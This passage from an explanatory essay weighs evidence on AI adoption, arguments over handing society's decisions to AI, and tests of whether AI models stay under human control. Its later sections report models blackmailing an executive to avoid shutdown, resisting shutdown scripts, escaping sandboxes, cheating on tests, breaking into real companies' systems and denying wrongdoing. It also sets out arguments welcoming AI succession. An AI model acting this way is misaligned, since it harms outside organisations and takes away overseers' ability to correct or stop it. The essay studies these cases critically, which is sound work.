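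That is a sixteenfold increase in about a year, on tasks close to ordinary paid work. It shows that useful ability can improve almost as fast as exam scores. A client wrote the brief for each task and a person judged the result, so the index doesn't measure how much authority people are giving AI. It also doesn't measure how many clients have started hiring AI.

Programmers have gone further than most workers in using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) tracks 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, did double per developer, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise. This is good evidence that AI can speed up a task without an obvious loss of quality, although faults that nobody has found yet would not show up as reversals. Managers still set the goal, but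 the title suggests that people had less control over reviewing the code.

Looking beyond a single company, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Something other than writing code, perhaps testing or deciding what is worth making, now limits how much software people get, which is the kind of bottleneck Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. These results also concern tasks rather than authority, but if human decisions are the bottleneck, that would be a sign that people still hold authority.

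In the wider economy, adoption looked slow in early 2026. The Indian Express cites a large survey from the National Bureau of Economic Research in which 80% of firms reported no effect of AI on their productivity or employment. In a Gallup poll at the end of 2025, 38% of employees said their workplace had integrated AI, almost the same share as three months earlier. Even Altman called the spread of AI "surprisingly slow". All of this predates the strongest models of 2026, so it is better evidence about the first three years of ChatGPT than about the present.

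### Employment of young people

Kulveit and colleagues think people's influence depends on how much employers still need them, which studies of employment measure. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In *Generative AI* (2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment.

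It is hard to know how much of this AI has caused. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a weak market for new workers may explain part of the pattern elsewhere. If AI is the cause, the damage so far is concentrated in entry-level jobs, where Drago and Laine expected it to start, and is still far from a general loss of bargaining power. But a firm that stops training juniors will have fewer people in ten years who could take the work back from AI or tell whether AI was doing it well.

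### Judgement handed over in conversation

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closest to measuring the authority people give AI, although in private life rather than in institutions. Sharma and colleagues used an automated system to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for cases where the AI might lead someone to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that wasn't their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were much higher when people discussed relationships or how to live.

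In some conversations, Claude judged whether a user's partner was in the wrong. In others, it wrote an entire personal message that the user seems to have sent unchanged. A user who does this has let Claude decide what to say to someone they care about, as well as write it. Conversations with the potential for this sort of harm became more common over time, and users rated them higher than other conversations.

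The study is limited to one company's product, and it usually measures the potential for harm because researchers couldn't see what people did afterwards. A rate below one in a thousand is also reassuring about most use. But the ratings are a problem for the view that market forces will keep people in charge. If customers prefer an assistant that decides for them, a company that encourages them to think for themselves may lose business. Narayanan and Kapoor's market argument depends on poor control producing errors that customers dislike, so it fails when customers enjoy giving up control.

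### Which predictions have held

The distinction between capability and impact has held up well. Models improved enormously between early 2025 and late 2026, but employment has changed only in places, and software releases have risen far less than coding activity. The prediction that people's work would shift towards directing AI has also come true for many programmers and AI researchers, but it took only about two years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected transformations to take decades. They could reply that these workers know AI best and that their work is the easiest to test. But the Remote Labor Index suggests that applications for other kinds of work may follow sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

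Their statement in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement now looks wrong. OpenAI's September report says the company now has an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Their own experiment supports a narrower claim, that AI couldn't yet do open-ended research alone in summer 2026.

They also expected AI to be far ahead of people, as it is in chess, in only a few intellectual tasks. Mathematics now looks like a counterexample, because models have solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor would compare the models with mathematicians who use AI, but if those mathematicians contribute little beyond choosing the problem, they are like a chess player who accepts the computer's move. Studies of adoption don't test the more specific predictions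 about forecasting and persuasion.

The evidence on control is mixed. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend these familiar methods, and OpenAI was able to use them. But it tightened the restrictions only after the agents had got out, even though it had strong commercial reasons to do so earlier.

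In their guide, they wrote that if they were wrong, they would probably be wrong about all of it. So far they have been right that the economy would change slowly and too confident about the pace of AI research, which suggests that the parts of their view depend on each other less than they thought.

Their central disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues remains open because none of these studies measures how much authority institutions have given to AI. A chief executive could keep all her formal powers and still follow an AI's advice on every important question. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as describing a similar future, in which executives defer to AI on most or all of a company's big decisions. Surveys of AI use would count that executive as an adopter, and an employment study would count her as employed. To find out whether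 she was still in charge, researchers would need to know how often she rejected the advice and whether her company could manage if she did.

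## Whether a future run by AI could be a good one

A chief executive who follows an AI's advice on every important question may run an excellent company. Suppose whole societies did the same and life improved every year. Some people would call this a success and others a disaster, even if they agreed about all that had happened and would happen next. Their disagreement would be about what makes a future good, so better forecasts couldn't settle it.

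### Four standards for a good outcome

People who argue about AGI judge its outcomes by at least four standards, often without saying which. Survival means only that humanity still exists. Welfare means people live long, healthy and enjoyable lives. Self-government means people make the main decisions about their societies and can change those decisions later. Total value counts everything good in any life, human or machine.

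The table applies these standards to four possible futures.

| Future | Survival | Welfare | Self-government | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People decide and prosper | Yes | Yes | Yes | High, but perhaps far below what AI minds could add |
| AI decides and people are well kept | Yes, while the AI allows it | Yes | No | Depends on what else the AI does |
| People decide, but progress is slow and diseases remain | Yes | Only partly | Yes | Low for now, though it could rise later |
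| Humans are gone and AI minds flourish | No | No | No | Possibly the highest, if AI minds have experiences that matter |

For most people, the hardest choice is between comfort under AI rule and slow progress under human rule. Suppose a reliable forecast showed that people would live to 150 under AI rule, while many would still die of cancer at 60 under human rule. Someone who judges by welfare would choose AI rule, but someone who judges by self-government might still refuse it, and neither would be wrong about the facts.

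People who object to AI rule often do so partly because an AI in charge might do badly and nobody could correct it. A guarantee that it would always do well would remove that concern, but it wouldn't satisfy people who think humanity should run its own affairs even if it does so worse. Nobody can give such a guarantee, so both groups now oppose many of the same things. If AI proved reliable over many years, their positions would diverge, because only the first group would have a reason to object less.

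AI minds could have more total value than humans simply because there could be so many of them. Suppose 10 billion people have lives worth one unit each and use a thousandth of the available resources, which could otherwise support a trillion AI minds. If there is a 10% chance that these minds have experiences, and each life would then be worth half a unit, their expected value is 50 billion units, five times the human total. At a 1% chance, it is 5 billion, half the human total, so the ranking depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

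Even so, total value gives little reason to let people disappear. In the example, keeping all 10 billion people would take a thousandth of the AI minds' resources. The AI minds would lose at most 50 million units of value and the people would add 10 billion, so the total is higher with both kinds of mind than with only one. Someone who cares about total value may want AI minds to have most of the universe, but would need another reason to want humanity gone.

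### The case for succession

Some people have welcomed succession, in which AI replaces humanity as the leading form of intelligence. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that humanity would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He didn't consider this a tragedy. He expected the machines to inherit human culture, develop much faster than biology allows, and remember almost everything about the people who made them. People would benefit from the machines' work for a time and then, like aged parents, "silently fade away".

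Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, defended a similar view in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", urging people to prepare for succession and not resist it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no common government or agreed view of how to run the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, and that they won't stop at the human level. Over time, he said, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He concluded that succession, either to AI or to people enhanced by it, is inevitable. He thinks people can choose whether to regard these successors as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear.

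This reasoning gives more grounds to expect AI to take control than to welcome it. Wisdom of Crowds' *Remainder Humanism* quotes Elon Musk predicting that "AI's gonna be in charge", but he has also backed technology to amplify the human brain so that people can keep up. The prediction isn't certain. Countries without a common government have still agreed to ban biological weapons and to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although they would be far more tempted to cheat over superintelligence.

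The moral case for AI successors rests mostly on comparing them to children. Parents usually hope their children will outlive them, and accept that the children will want different things. But children can normally thrive without the rest of the family dying out. Anyone who built humanity's successor would also be deciding for everybody else's children, whereas parents decide for themselves to have a child.

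Sam Altman once wrote in similar terms. In a 2017 blog post, quoted in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he said that people could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or could work out how to merge with it. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. Altman preferred the merge, so the post doesn't endorse human extinction, but it is far from his present insistence that people must stay in control. In an Effective Altruism Forum post introducing a podcast about interviews with AI researchers, Qureshi says that a few of them go further and hope for a world run by machines.

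### Which successors would be worth having

In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Paul Christiano described two ways it could be good for AI to spread through the universe and achieve its goals. The AI might want what people want, or it might want something different and flourish on its own terms, and people might be glad for it. He called an AI of the second kind a good successor if people would be right to hand the future to it. He spent most of his time on alignment but thought building a good successor was a plausible fallback.

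Christiano rejected the view that almost any advanced AI would qualify. He thought an AI could end up with goals as empty as making paperclips. He also distinguished whether an AI's welfare matters from whether it should have control. People could owe an AI decent treatment, as they do a prisoner or a pet, without owing it control of the future. He considered one candidate, a simulated civilisation that had evolved much as humanity did and would have been willing to hand over its own world if the positions had been reversed, but AI companies are not training anything like that.

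His essay exposes a gap in the case for succession. Moravec and Sutton give reasons to expect AI to be more capable than people, but a good successor also needs aims worth achieving. The orthogonality thesis implies that ability doesn't guarantee such aims, and developers can't yet check which aims a model has. People's sympathy for an AI would be a poor test, because a company could design the AI to attract it. A mistake could fill the future with machines that experience nothing, so even someone who judges only by total value has a strong reason to delay succession until researchers understand much more about AI minds.

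### Comfort under AI rule

A more common view is that humanity would survive and be better off with AI in charge. Writing for Axios, Mills (2026) explains the reasoning in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. If AI had proved better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to insist on staying in charge. Supporters give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that if the cars are clearly safer, people should drive much less or stop.

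The journalist Garrison Lovely rejects the conclusion that AI should be in charge, but he explains its appeal in his newsletter Obsolete. If robots became strictly better surgeons than people, it could be wrong to let people operate on one another. The same could happen in one field after another, until leaving people in charge looked like letting an eight-year-old dock a cruise ship. He notes that Musk, Amodei and Hassabis have all cited Iain Banks's Culture novels as a guiding vision. People in the Culture have abundance and immense personal freedom, but artificial Minds make the major decisions.

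An individual might lose little control over society. In a country of 100 million voters, a single vote almost never decides the outcome, and many people today live under governments they can't vote out. Someone who moved from such a country to the Culture would have far more control over her own life and hardly less over her society.

But voters have power as a group even when each has very little, and they can remove a government that treats them badly. Under permanent AI rule, people would have to rely on the AI's continued goodwill. According to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026), Altman said on 16 November that a cure for cancer would be a terrible sales pitch if people had to live like Labradors in exchange, pampered by machines but with no say in the future. A Labrador may have an excellent life, but people make plans for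 their towns and countries and resent being overruled, so losing self-government could also reduce their welfare.

### Dean Ball's "human chauvinism"

Dean Ball, who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks people should refuse AI rule even if it would treat them well. OpenAI published his essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026), adapted from a Harvard lecture, with a note that the views are his own. The title is his term for an expectation, usually whispered or left unsaid, that AI will end human primacy in the world.

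Ball argues that competition could bring this about, because owners who find that people only slow their companies down will step back, as Dunn's did. The results could be very good for people if the machines held them in high regard. People could also become irrelevant, or a few could hold extraordinary power over the rest. Ball objects to all these outcomes because people would lose their primacy in each.

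Ball told Mills that this view is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but added that people don't always think it is good. The consensus is therefore partly a prediction, and someone could share it while trying hard to prevent the outcome. Neither of them offers a survey of how many people welcome the prospect.

In the positive part of the lecture, as reported by the Harvard Salient, a student magazine, Ball calls his attitude "human chauvinism". He argues that people are justified in keeping control of civilisation because they built it. AI systems may join the conversation, he says, but it must remain a human one. This argument has the advantage of not requiring people to be better than machines at anything. By contrast, what the scholar Leif Weatherby calls "remainder humanism" defends humanity by pointing to what machines can't yet do well, a defence that weakens with each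 new model.

The Salient's reviewer agrees that people should keep their primacy but finds Ball's reasons empty. Ball speaks of wealth, knowledge and freedom, and of people who use AI to ask "new and bolder questions", but gives no account of virtue or of what a good human life is. The reviewer takes him to value an activity only because a human is doing it, and wants AI to help people become freer and better at choosing well. The reviewer also blames Ball's silence on OpenAI's commercial interests, but that is a guess about Ball's motives and doesn't affect whether his argument works.

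The criticism is partly right. Building something doesn't usually entitle a group to control it forever, and a history that includes slavery and genocide weakens humanity's case for ruling. But Ball may not need a complete theory of the good life. People disagree deeply about religion, family and work, and self-government lets them live together without settling those questions. A government that had to make everyone virtuous by one standard would leave them less free to disagree.

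A more serious problem is that human primacy isn't the same as self-government. If a dictator controlled an obedient AI, a human would still be in charge, but almost everyone else would lose their say. According to the Salient, Ball was willing to restrict information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps to nationalise the industry. Such measures could protect human primacy while concentrating power. Someone who values self-government should therefore ask whether humans would be in control and which humans they would be.

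### The quarrel over handover

In November 2026, leaders of the AI companies began to argue publicly about handover, which means deliberately passing major decisions about society from people to AI systems. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman told the New York Times on 18 November that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea", and that it could happen by accident or by design. Four days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI executive, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI.

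On 25 November, Mills reported that such remarks were aimed at Anthropic. Her unnamed sources said that some of its employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mowshowitz thinks the "top AI executives" in the report are mainly OpenAI's, and OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers and staff. The report is reasonable evidence that some people at Anthropic hold this view, but it doesn't show how widespread the view is or whether it guides company policy.

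Mills also cites an old Anthropic slide containing the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Lovely attributes the slide to Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, and reports that the phrase appeared in brackets in a question about the company's vision for a better world over the next 5, 10 and 15 years. Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. It may have been half a joke. The slide shows that someone senior at the company was thinking in these terms, but it is weak evidence of a plan.

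Amodei's own words are better evidence, and they are mixed. In a New York Times interview in February, he said that where lives and safety are at stake, people will "really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research teams and order humans around. But Mills also quotes him as saying there will be many cases where people want to stay in charge, even if they make worse decisions.

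The most disputed passage is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei considers how people might get an income once AI does most of the work. One possibility is an economy of AI systems that distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", with their judgement ultimately derived from human values. Amodei lists this alongside a universal basic income and other ideas, and says they all have tremendous possible problems, so he was speculating, not making a proposal. Still, an AI that decided what to reward in people would have enormous influence over how they lived, and he expresses little alarm about that in the passage.

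### Amodei's line between tasks and government

Amodei replied to Mills the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of his post. Amodei compares rule by AI with autocracy, whose defenders have claimed since ancient Greece that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts the claim, but says that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, confirms that this matches Amodei's other public statements.

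This argument for self-government is stronger than human chauvinism, because it also explains what would be wrong with rule by a kind and competent human king. But it doesn't fully explain why humans should govern alone. If some AI minds turned out to have interests of their own, they could use the same argument to ask for a vote. A company could run a million copies of its model on election day, which would be a practical reason to refuse. But that is a reason to design AI representation carefully, and Ball would probably want to exclude AIs from control anyway.

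Amodei separates governing from doing particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He calls handing government to AI a terrible idea. He says automating tasks will save many lives but may need limits where AI builds its own successors or where people lose jobs faster than they can adapt. He adds that people can't always trust AI's work on alignment and may prefer to do some things themselves.

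His distinction works well for clear cases, but many tasks also involve governing. Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed left and two patients, and an AI chooses between them. This is the kind of life-critical task Amodei wants to turn over to AI, but it also requires deciding whether to favour the younger patient, the sicker one or the one who arrived first. If most hospitals used the same model, its way of choosing would become national policy without a vote in any legislature. If lawmakers noticed that the task required such a rule, they could avoid this by setting the rule themselves and letting the AI apply it.

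Amodei accepts that there are many hard cases and says that no single decision-maker should settle them all. In a passage quoted in Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he also accuses some rival executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. Constantin (2026), *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with him about the slogans. Amodei's criticism has some merit, since every leading company sells agents that take over more of people's work. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* points out that he didn't address his earlier remarks. It also notes that Anthropic told investors Claude had written over 90% of the contributions to its code in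 September, while Amodei now says that AI's role in building AI may need limits.

Lovely objects that Amodei's commitment to democracy starts too late. A democratic process would begin with a vote on whether to build a general substitute for human labour, and nobody has held one. In a September interview with CBS, Amodei said he favoured some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments but that it would be "the work of years". He also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as next year. Legislatures rarely vote on a technology before someone invents it and can usually regulate it afterwards, but this is a much weaker defence of building AGI, which its own developers think could escape human control. Lovely also claims that no public would vote to build AGI, but this is a guess.

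### Mowshowitz's "The Plan is No Plan"

Mowshowitz thinks the quarrel hides how much the companies have in common. In his view, their leaders talk about democracy and human control because they know the public doesn't want a handover, but none of them has a stable plan for keeping people in charge once superintelligence exists. He thinks every alternative he has seen would either fall apart or lead to something worse. He sums this up as "The Plan is No Plan", and says the only better course he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

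Researchers at the companies dispute the goal he attributes to them more than the difficulty. Jan Leike of Anthropic denies supporting the silent consensus. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants to use AI to monitor other AI, and to keep well-aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones can't endanger the world. Barak also says developers won't achieve this on their current course. Mowshowitz replies that the approach would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

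A pseudonymous OpenAI employee, roon, writes that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that organisations have done best by betting on AI and, whatever their original goal, end up giving more of themselves to AI. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument, but roon's example is AI companies.

Mowshowitz makes a good case that nobody has published a convincing plan, but that doesn't show that none is possible. His own preferred course is also unstable without enforcement, because a country that broke a ban on superintelligence might gain an advantage over those that kept it. OpenAI moved towards his position on 30 November, when Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't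 say who would check that companies kept to the proposed limits.

### A handover that people choose

If a country held a fair referendum and voted to let AI run its government, people who value self-government would find it hard to object, since refusing the result would also overrule the voters. Democracies already delegate some decisions to unelected experts. Many let a central bank set interest rates, for example, because politicians are tempted to cut rates before elections. This seems legitimate because the legislature sets the bank's aim, can dismiss its governors under certain conditions, and can change the law.

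John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's freedom doesn't include the freedom to sell himself into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that was supposed to justify it. A vote to give up control permanently has the same problem, and it would also bind people who voted against it or weren't yet born. Lovely similarly distinguishes individuals choosing to hand specific decisions to machines from a few technologists making a permanent choice for everyone.

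A reversible handover could avoid much of this. Voters might let an AI run the health budget for five years, after which the power would return to officials unless voters renewed it. Automatic expiry matters because those who want the AI to continue would have to win the vote. The Roman republic used a similar safeguard, appointing dictators for at most six months in an emergency. The limit worked for centuries but failed when Sulla and then Julius Caesar held the office without it.

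The legal right to end the arrangement would also have to remain usable. Officials would need to keep practising the work, and the AI would have to accept dismissal. Voters would need information about the AI's performance that it hadn't written or selected, because otherwise a vote to renew might show only that the AI was persuasive. These conditions would have to hold at every review. If people had a 90% chance of being able to take the power back at each five-year review, they would have only about a 35% chance of being able to do so at all ten reviews over 50 years.

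Keeping the handover reversible would also give up some of its benefits. Keeping trained officials costs money, human review slows the AI down, and hospitals couldn't rebuild everything around a system that might be gone in five years. With a reversible handover, the AI would be closer to a powerful civil servant than a ruler. Someone who judges by welfare might think this arrangement gives up too much. It could be acceptable to someone who judges by self-government, who might even count it as self-government, since people would be choosing how to make their decisions and could choose again.

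People could try this in one service or one country first, so that others could compare the results and take in anyone who wanted to leave. Supporters of a faster and fuller handover can reply that caution also does irreversible harm, because some patients would die waiting for better AI. That harm is real, but only a society that refuses permanent AI rule leaves later generations free to decide for themselves.

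## Evidence on whether AI systems stay under human direction

Voters could end an AI's five-year term only if the AI accepted dismissal. Since 2025 researchers have tested whether models accept replacement and shutdown, and whether they stay out of systems they aren't allowed to enter. In 2026 several models broke into real organisations' computers, and their developers published long investigations. Most of the evidence concerns agents that worked for long periods without supervision, often after testers had switched off the usual safeguards.

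### Blackmail and shutdown tests

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers office jobs in fictional companies, where they could read and send email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80% of the time. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the company's plans and the model's goal, most models didn't blackmail anyone. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

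The blackmail fits the theory that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown. But Lynch and colleagues wrote the scenario so that blackmail was nearly the only way to avoid shutdown, and they knew of no case outside a test. The study shows that models in mid-2025 could behave this way under pressure, but not how often they would do so in a real office.

Schlatter and colleagues tested shutdown more directly in 2025. They gave thirteen models a series of simple maths problems, and partway through told them that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer more problems. In the worst case, a model resisted in 97% of runs, although its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for the other twelve models could well count as evidence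 against widespread resistance.

The models were instructed both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and some may have misjudged which took priority. The clarity of the shutdown instruction did affect the results. The reason for an AI's resistance would hardly matter to a minister trying to switch off a budgeting system, but it matters a good deal to developers, because better instructions and training may fix a confusion about priorities more easily than a lasting preference for staying on.

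### Results for newer models

In autumn 2026 Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. In most of the more than 1,800 scenarios, a model could finish the task only by leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, although he disputes other parts of the company's assessment.

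OpenAI's newer models did worse than an older one on a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release. AISI gave the models simulated hacking exercises and checked whether they attacked parties outside the task. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack in a small set of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2% (Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*). Astra's rate fell substantially when AISI told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. Yet in OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as Sol. A newer model can therefore behave better in everyday work but worse in a particular kind of difficult task.

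AISI also looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests, such as searching online for the answer or attacking systems outside the exercise. All five models it examined cheated without prompting, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and attributed much of the difference between models to how developers trained them. That is mildly encouraging, since developers can change their training.

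### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. It had found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. It later found a fourth case, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In each case, Anthropic had asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the model connected.

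| Model | What it did | What it made of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database | Kept writing that everything was simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four runs, copying user data and deleting records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
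| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | Took the internet for a replica, then stopped when it recognised its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet examined this case in the same depth |

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. By September it no longer took that reasoning at face value. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified real systems at only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, meaning that the models kept trying to finish a task even when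 this could cause harm.

Anthropic then reran the incident from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. In 88% of reruns with these signs, the model wrote that its target might be real, compared with about 11% without them, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It abandoned the original route completely only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet.

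In another experiment, Anthropic reminded the model to touch nothing outside the exercise. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when three turns of its own work followed it. This is worrying for long tasks because a person may state the limits once and leave the agent to work for a day.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. When it simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But tests before Mythos 5's release had shown no sign of misconduct this severe and had ranked its behaviour as better than that of most earlier Claude models. Anthropic has since added tests for this kind of situation. This makes the good results for Mythos 5.2 more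 meaningful, but only for failures the company now knows to look for.

A separate incident at AISI in July is harder to explain as a mistake about internet access, because AISI had deliberately allowed that access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get a real software developer to accept malicious code. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent denied any wrongdoing when another user flagged the code, so Anthropic's finding of no concealment doesn't apply to this case. The developer refused the code, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

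AISI researchers later recreated the situation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in other companies' models. Confusion about what is real therefore can't fully explain the attacks.

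### OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's systems

News accounts of the Hugging Face incident differ on how many agents took part, and OpenAI's own summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives no number. According to the summary, in May and June the company began training several research models that it never intended to release. Agents that were supposed to work separately started leaving one another messages on an internal service, and some reached the internet. One team noticed signs of this in late May, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't understand its significance, and testing resumed.

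Some of the agents, stuck on a difficult hacking test, began looking for its solutions on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, ran their own code on its production servers and obtained some private data. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) puts the number of servers at 41. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). OpenAI's alarms alerted staff only on 19 July, when agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

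OpenAI concluded that cheating was a primary cause. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly inferred that the grader would also check how they got it. Some therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days to score points, like Wiener's war-gaming machine, although the attacks could not earn any.

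Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. This is the clearest example so far of the resource-gathering that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, although it grew out of an assigned test. Other agents refused, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another paused, noting that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, but continued after a fellow agent with no authority posted "GO."

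OpenAI ran these tests without its normal protections. It later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI nonetheless calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

### Loss of control or poor security

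Amodei treats the incident as an early sign that developers could lose control of their systems. He adds that similar but smaller incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic (Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*). On this view, the limited damage is not very reassuring, because OpenAI took more than a week to find out what its agents had done.

Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert and entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, thinks the public has imagined a science-fiction story. He tells Mounk that the agents didn't break out of anything, because the test environment had failed completely, and he blames "incompetence and negligence". OpenAI had switched off the safety controls, which he compares to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens. The supposed horde of agents was one program run many times in parallel on different problems. Kaplan accepts that such systems can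 do a lot of damage and, like other products, need proper controls, but he denies that they have goals of their own.

Some security specialists agree with much of this. Recorded Future titled its piece *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar says the incident is more about containment than about attackers, and argues that 30-year-old security practices still determine the outcome.

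OpenAI's report supports the charge of poor security, since staff missed an early warning and left these tests unmonitored. But poor security only explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, not why some continued after writing that they had no permission. The point about one program is also less comforting than Kaplan suggests, because a thousand copies of a model share its flaws, as would ten military units run by one model.

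The evidence better supports Kaplan's claim about goals. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the model was pursuing the exercise it had been given. Anthropic was also "fairly confident" that the misconduct of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, served the user's task rather than a hidden aim, even though early versions sometimes hid what they had done (Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*). None of the incidents shows a model behaving well for months while it waits for a chance to take power, which is the possibility MIRI fears most.

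However, an assigned task can be dangerous on its own, as in the example of calculating digits of pi. The incidents support the theory's claim that agents under pressure will seek access they were never given, but give little support to its claim about hidden goals. If Kaplan is right that these are tools with poor controls, clear limits and ordinary safeguards should nearly eliminate the misconduct and keep doing so as models improve. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is good evidence for his view, though the reminder that lost much of its effect after three turns is evidence against it.

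### Training better conduct

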